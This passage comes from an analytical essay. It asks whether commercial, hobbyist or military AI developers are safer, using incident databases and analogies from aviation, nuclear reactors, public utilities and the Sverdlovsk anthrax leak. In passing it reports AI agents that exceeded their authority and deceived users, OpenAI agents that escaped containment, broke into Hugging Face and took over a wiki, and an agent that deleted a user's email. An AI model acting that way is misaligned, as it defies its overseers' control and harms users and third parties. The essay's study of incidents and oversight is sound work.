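By 11 March, officials were saying that a preliminary inquiry pointed to a US strike and a probable intelligence error (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and in May its commander said the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the strike was still under investigation. The Pentagon hadn't released the findings by 26 November, when O'Connor (2026) reviewed AI's role in the war in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

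An official told reporters that the delay was due to the number of failures involved, some of which went back years. That may be true, and a report on targeting could also reveal secrets to an enemy. But Hugging Face could publish its own evidence without OpenAI's cooperation, while the families in Minab can't find out who approved the target unless the organisation that fired the missiles releases the records.

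Palantir has shareholders, but it counts as a military developer here because it built Maven for armed forces. The customer set the pace, supplied the data and decided how many people would check the results. Minab is therefore weak evidence about how well defence contractors write software, but better evidence about what happens when a customer wants speed and the people at risk are not its own.

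### Why incident databases can't rank the sectors

Incident databases might allow a fairer comparison than three famous cases. The AI Incident Database had listed more than 1,300 incidents by the first half of 2026. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from news reports. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It had 44 cases by mid-2026, and in 25 of them the agent both exceeded its authority and used some form of deception.

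These collections are useful for learning how AI fails, but their totals depend on what counts as one incident. The OECD's monitor covers the Hugging Face break-in in at least two entries. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) treats it as part of a series of escapes and states that no direct harm had yet occurred. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines it with the wiki episode and finds that the agents directly caused harm. AI wrote both summaries. Similarly, the malicious OpenClaw skills could count as one incident or 341.

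Whoever counts incidents also has to decide whether AI caused the harm. If Palantir is right about Minab, the strike was an intelligence failure and might not belong in an AI database, but if Bloomberg's sources are right, it is one of the worst AI incidents on record. Even then, a simple count would give it the same weight as a chatbot giving a customer the wrong refund.

Even a perfect definition would leave two numbers missing: how much people use each sector's AI, and what share of its failures become public. The real failure rate is

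failures per use = public reports ÷ (share of failures reported × number of uses)

Suppose a database holds 200 reports about commercial AI, 100 about hobbyist AI and 10 about military AI. The table shows the failure rate under two guesses about disclosure, using invented figures for the number of tasks.

| | Commercial | Hobbyist | Military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reports | 200 | 100 | 10 |
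| Tasks performed | 1 billion | 50 million | 10 million |
| Reports per million tasks | 0.2 | 2 | 1 |
| *First guess:* share of failures reported | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Failures per million tasks | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| *Second guess:* share of failures reported | 1% | 20% | 50% |
| Failures per million tasks | 20 | 10 | 2 |

Commercial AI looks the most dangerous by number of reports, but the safest by reports per task, where hobbyist AI looks the worst. If the first guess about disclosure is right, military AI has the highest failure rate, ten times that of commercial AI. If the second guess is right, the same reports and task counts give the reverse order.

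The first guess seems closer to the truth to me, because the Pentagon has kept even the Minab findings secret for months. But I'm not confident, because in the wiki episode OpenAI knew about some of its agents' unauthorised behaviour and told nobody outside the company. The public probably heard of it only because a few researchers rebuilt the deleted pages. Companies may have many more failures of this kind inside their own networks, where no outside company like Hugging Face would notice them.

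Better reporting rules would help more in some sectors than in others. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should include and what records developers should keep so that investigators can request them. OpenAI could trace its agents' behaviour back to May because it had kept such records. The Pentagon also has records, but it decides who sees them. When OpenClaw, running on a private laptop, deletes its user's email, the only evidence may be on that laptop, and only the user can report the incident.

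## What do aviation, nuclear power and other industries show?

In aviation, companies, armed forces and amateurs all fly, and officials count their accidents and most of their flight hours, so their accident rates can be compared. AI incident databases, by contrast, do not record how much each group uses AI. Nuclear power, water supply and biological weapons research allow rougher comparisons.

### Airlines, private pilots and armed forces

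No scheduled US airline had a fatal accident in 2024, according to the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes*. In general aviation, 300 people on board died. The NTSB's *Statistical Reviews* define general aviation as all civil flying except airlines, commuter services and on-demand flights such as air taxis. Most of it is recreational, but it also includes flight training, firefighting and business trips.

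| Operator | What the rate counts | Rate per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled airlines, 2024 | Fatal accidents | 0.0 |
| General aviation, 2024 | Fatal accidents | 0.72 |
| General aviation, 2023 | All accidents | 3.86 |
| Armed forces, budget year 2024 | Class A mishaps | 2.02 |

The figure for all general aviation accidents comes from the *McSpadden Report* by AOPA, an association of private pilots. The military figure comes from Particle.news' *Pentagon Data Shows 55% Rise in Deadliest Military Flight Mishaps Since 2020*, which summarises data the Pentagon gave Congress.

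The military rate measures something different from the others because it counts Class A mishaps. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* defines these as mishaps that kill or permanently disable someone, destroy an aircraft or cost at least $2.5 million. Damage to a fighter jet can easily cost that much, while most small private aircraft are worth far less.

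Deaths per hour are easier to compare. Figures in the FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) work out to 1,748 deaths in about 133 million hours of private flying over the fiscal years 2020 to 2024, or 1.3 per 100,000 hours. The armed forces had 90 deaths in 222 Class A mishaps from 2020 to July 2024, and their mishap rate rose from 1.30 to 2.02 per 100,000 hours over that period. If the average was between those two rates, they flew 11 to 17 million hours and had 0.5 to 0.8 deaths per 100,000 hours. So military flying seems to have been less deadly per hour than private flying, even though many military aircraft carry more people.

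The airlines' zero makes them look safer than they are, because one crash can change it. In January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. US airlines fly roughly 20 million hours a year, so that crash adds only about 0.3 deaths per 100,000 hours, even though an airliner carries far more people than a private aircraft.

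Regulation explains part of the safety gap between airlines and private pilots. A US airline pilot generally needs 1,500 hours of flight experience, while a private pilot can qualify with 40. Airlines must also fly with two pilots, follow approved maintenance programmes and have trained dispatchers plan their flights. Private pilots often fly alone and decide for themselves whether the weather is good enough to fly.

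Armed forces train their pilots intensively but give them dangerous work, such as flying low at night or landing on ships. Even within the military, accident rates can vary a lot with the mission. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in 2006 the Marine Corps had 1.86 Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours and the Air Force had 0.90. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy’s Critical Flight Mishap Rate Highest In 11 Years* (2025) reports that in 2025 the Air Force had its fewest Class A mishaps in a decade, while the Navy had its highest rate in 11 years.

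These figures show that a strong incentive to be careful isn't enough to ensure safety. All but five of the 321 people who died in US civil aviation accidents in 2024 were on board, so private pilots risk their own lives when they are careless. Yet their flights have far more fatal accidents per hour than airline flights. The figures don't show that the profit motive makes airlines safe, because they can't separate the effects of rules, training and mission.

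The rates also reflect operators more than builders. Most private pilots fly aircraft that a company built, much as most hobbyists run AI models that a company trained.

### Do struggling airlines have more accidents?

A profit-motivated company may be unprofitable. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990) tested whether less profitable airlines had more accidents, using data on 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. Low profits could lead to accidents in several ways. For example, an airline short of cash may postpone maintenance, and one close to bankruptcy has little left to lose from a crash.

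Rose compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in the previous year. Rose adjusted for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and general improvements over time. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had about 7% fewer accidents. At early-1980s rates, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

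The main estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. But the estimate was larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own average over the years. This makes it less likely that profits and safety are linked only because good managers produce both. The effect was strongest for the smaller airlines in the sample, and the largest showed no clear effect. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may have had easier access to money or that regulators may have watched them more closely.

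Rose found a stronger pattern in less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986. Each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer incident reports among the smaller airlines, but higher margins were associated with more reports among the largest. Incident data are less reliable than accident data, however, because a careful airline may report more of its problems.

All 35 airlines wanted to make money, so Rose's results concern the effect of an airline's finances on safety rather than the effect of the profit motive. Government programmes can also run short of money. Hegseth told Congress that repeated stopgap budgets had harmed military aviation safety by delaying money for maintenance and flying hours. He had an obvious interest in blaming Congress, but the mechanism he described is similar to the one at a struggling airline.

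A later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found instead that airlines were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU, where its author, Peter Madsen, works. Madsen found that accidents became 7% less likely for every 10% gap between an airline's results and its profit goal. One explanation is that managers close to a target are the most tempted to cut safety spending to reach it. If so, a company's quarterly goals may matter as much for safety as its overall wealth.

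The economist Ian Savage notes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, although it is arguably the most important part of what they sell. He blames market failures for the lack of variety in safety among mainstream airlines. Airlines therefore reached a very low accident rate without passengers choosing between safer and riskier carriers.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, soon after Airbus began winning large orders for a more fuel-efficient rival. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the new version without simulator training, which would have cost airlines money. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training.

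The 737 MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manuals. False sensor readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

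The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one. A congressional investigation in 2020 blamed commercial pressure at Boeing and weak oversight by the FAA.

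The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, and comparing the readings of both sensors would have cost a small fraction of that. A profit-seeking company that understood the risk would have paid for the fix, but Boeing's managers underestimated the danger and had commercial reasons not to investigate further.

The US airline accident rate excludes both crashes because the airlines were foreign. It is therefore a poor measure of how carefully American companies build aircraft.

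### Reactors in a competitive market

Until the late 1990s, most US nuclear plants belonged to utilities, and state regulators set the utilities' prices to cover their costs. When many states opened electricity generation to competition, about half the reactors passed to companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared how safety shifted after the change at these reactors and at reactors that stayed under price regulation. This removes the effect of trends that all reactors shared. The table's estimates come from an earlier version of the study, which covered 103 reactors and appeared in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (Hausman, 2013).

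| Measure | Change after the transfer | Change for the same output |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned power changes | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions | −35% | −42% |

The second column adjusts for the transferred reactors running more of the time, which gave them more chances to fail. The estimates in the first column are imprecise, but they indicate that unplanned power changes or enforcement actions are unlikely to have risen by more than about 6%.

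Hausman thinks the new owners took better care of their reactors because shutdowns cost them more. A nuclear plant spent about 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour on fuel and other variable costs, compared with 4.1 cents at a coal or other fossil-fuel steam plant. If the fossil-fuel plant sets the market price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $450,000 in operating profit each day it is shut. A price-regulated utility, by contrast, could often pass the cost of replacement power on to its customers.

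In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) questioned the improvement. They corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods, and found much smaller effects. The effect on unplanned shutdowns was no longer statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) published a reply. There is stronger evidence that the transfers didn't noticeably reduce reactor safety than that they improved it.

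Results from one country may not apply elsewhere either. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) found that the effect of market reforms on the reliability of nuclear plants varied widely around the world, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada.

Hausman compares companies under two sets of rules, not companies with the state. The comparison also can't measure the most important risk, a catastrophic accident, because such accidents are too rare. In 2010 US law limited the industry's liability for such an accident to about $12 billion, with the government responsible for the rest. Hausman (2014) therefore warns that the profit motive alone wouldn't make owners careful enough. The result depends on a strong regulator that can shut an unsafe plant, so that owners lose revenue when they neglect safety.

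### The US Navy's reactors

The US Navy doesn't sell power from its reactors, yet it has an excellent safety record. Naval Reactors (2025), the office that runs the programme, reports 97 operating reactors and more than 7,600 reactor-years of experience. No reactor accident has caused a death at sea, according to WTOP's *America 250* (2026).

Most explanations begin with Admiral Hyman Rickover, who controlled the programme for three decades. He insisted on strict engineering standards and personal responsibility, of which he said, "You may share it with others, but your portion is not diminished" (American Nuclear Society, *Access anywhere, anytime*). A small headquarters still controls the laboratories, shipyards, suppliers and training, and decides who may work on the reactors (Naval Reactors, 2021). Before the Minab strike, by contrast, it was unclear who was supposed to catch outdated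 data.

The technology may deserve some of the credit. According to an opinion article in SpaceDaily, Rickover chose the pressurised water reactor, a basically sound design that most nuclear power plants now use too. The same management might have done worse with a reactor in which mistakes were more dangerous.

The navy's record is also less exceptional than it looks. No accident at a US commercial reactor has killed anyone through radiation either, though the Three Mile Island plant had a partial meltdown in 1979. That is one meltdown in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. If the navy's reactors had the same risk, they would have about a one in five chance of running for 7,600 reactor-years without a meltdown. Much of the evidence for the navy's record is secret and comes from the programme itself.

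Other military reactors have done much worse than the US Navy's. In January 1961 an explosion at SL-1, a small US Army reactor in Idaho, killed its three operators. That July a cooling failure on the Soviet submarine K-19 exposed the crew to radiation, and eight of them died within weeks. None of these programmes had to make a profit, so the absence of a profit motive can't explain why the US Navy did better.

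NASA didn't have to make a profit either. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing seven astronauts, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called managers' attitudes "clearly overconfident" and found that NASA's safety system had weakened. SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* describes how Congress then questioned the head of Naval Reactors about what NASA could learn from the navy.

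### Do public plants break the law more often?

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) comes closer to isolating the effect of ownership, because it compares public and private organisations that do similar work under the same law. It covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. It controls for differences such as size, past violations, location and local poverty.

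| Type of violation | Government-owned, compared with private |
|---|---|
| Any breach of air pollution rules | 9% more likely |
| High-priority breach of air pollution rules | 20% more likely |
| Breach of drinking water health standards | 14% more |
| Missed water tests, late reports and similar failures | 29% more |

The last row is probably the best evidence about management, because a missed test is usually the utility's own fault, while a utility can break a health standard because its river is dirty.

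Konisky and Teodoro argue that public bodies find it harder than companies to comply with the law and face weaker penalties for breaking it. A company can often raise its prices to pay for a new filter, while a public utility may need politicians to approve the money. A fine on a company hurts its owners and may help its competitors, but taxpayers bear a fine on a public body. Regulators also can't credibly threaten to shut down a town's only water supplier or the US Navy.

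Public bodies can appeal to politicians as well. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost several disputes over whether its Tellico Dam broke environmental law, then got an exemption from Congress.

The evidence that regulators treat public facilities more leniently is weaker than the evidence on violations. Public power plants and hospitals that broke air pollution rules were about 20% less likely to be fined than private ones. The differences in other penalties for these plants and hospitals, and in formal action against water utilities, were small and not statistically significant.

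The gaps in compliance are small in absolute terms. Public ownership raised the yearly chance of an air pollution breach by about one percentage point, and added one missed water test or similar failure every five or six years. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large polluter, the difference in air pollution breaches was no longer statistically significant. They couldn't assign ownership at random, and regulators may miss violations.

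The sample is limited evidence about armies, because only 15 of the power plants belonged to the federal government and most of the public ones were local. Many private American hospitals are non-profits, which also limits what the sample shows about the profit motive. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky cautioned against treating the results as a simple case for privatisation, which can reduce accountability. Stronger incentives and more help for public bodies might also close the gap.

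### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In spring 1979, workers at a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and nobody replaced it. The machines ran for several hours and released anthrax spores over part of the city, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Soviet reports counted 96 cases and 66 deaths. Witnesses put the death toll at about 105, but the true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

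Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States said in 1980 that a military accident was the likely cause, but some allies and independent experts thought the evidence was thin. President Boris Yeltsin, who was the region's Communist Party chief when the leak happened, admitted the military's role 13 years later, in May 1992, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in ’79* (1992) reported.

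Outside scientists then confirmed it by mapping where the victims had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow zone running south from the facility, in line with the wind just before the outbreak, and livestock had died farther along the same line. The Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* summarizes their study, which *Science* published in 1994. Tissue samples that local pathologists had saved also helped disprove the story about meat, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*.

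Companies hide faults too, as Boeing did with MCAS. But airlines, crash investigators and Congress could all demand answers from Boeing, and the public learned of MCAS within weeks of the first crash. At Sverdlovsk, the Soviet military controlled the site and the secret police controlled the records. The country also had no free press or independent courts, so the 13-year delay reflects its political system as well as military secrecy. Sverdlovsk is an extreme case, and nobody can say how typical it is, because the most successful cover-ups are never discovered.

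### Which lessons carry over to AI?

Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly because their hazards were known and changed slowly. Engineers have studied pressurised water reactors for about 70 years, and an aircraft design can stay in service for decades. Investigators can therefore fix a fault and expect the repair to stay useful for a long time. AI companies replace their leading models every few months and still can't list all the ways a model might fail. The navy's methods would be hard to combine with the Pentagon's target of deploying new models within 30 days.

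AI also lacks agreed measures of failure. Hausman couldn't count meltdowns, so the study used fires and unplanned shutdowns, which probably become more common as the risk of disaster rises. AI companies could publish how many times per million tasks their monitors catch an agent taking an unauthorized action. Researchers could then check whether that rate changes after a developer goes public or takes on military work. This would work well for ordinary unreliability, but badly for misalignment that causes no small failures before a serious one.

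The nuclear result applies to AI only if unsafe systems stop earning money. A reactor that fails has to shut down, and the regulator can keep it shut. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice can keep serving other customers, and no US regulator has clear permanent authority to switch it off. Giving a regulator that power could give AI companies a stronger financial reason to prevent failures, as nuclear operators have. The 737 MAX shows that the regulator would also need enough experts of its own to avoid relying on the company's judgement.

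Konisky and Teodoro's argument depends less on the technology. An AI regulator would have as much difficulty punishing an army as an environmental regulator has punishing a public utility, and probably more, since an army can cite national security and keep the evidence secret. Armed forces would therefore need other controls in place of the fines and liability rules that work on companies. For example, inspectors could have access to secret records and the power to stop a programme.

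Private flying is a poor guide to hobbyist AI because a careless pilot mostly endangers the people on board, while a careless AI developer can harm strangers anywhere. The FAA's rules for home-built aircraft may be more useful. The FAA lets amateurs build and fly these aircraft, but normally requires a period of test flights in a limited area and forbids carrying passengers for pay. Websites that host AI models could similarly require tests before distributing powerful ones. But unlike a dangerous home-built aircraft, which an inspector can ground, an open-weight model can't be recalled once people have copied it.
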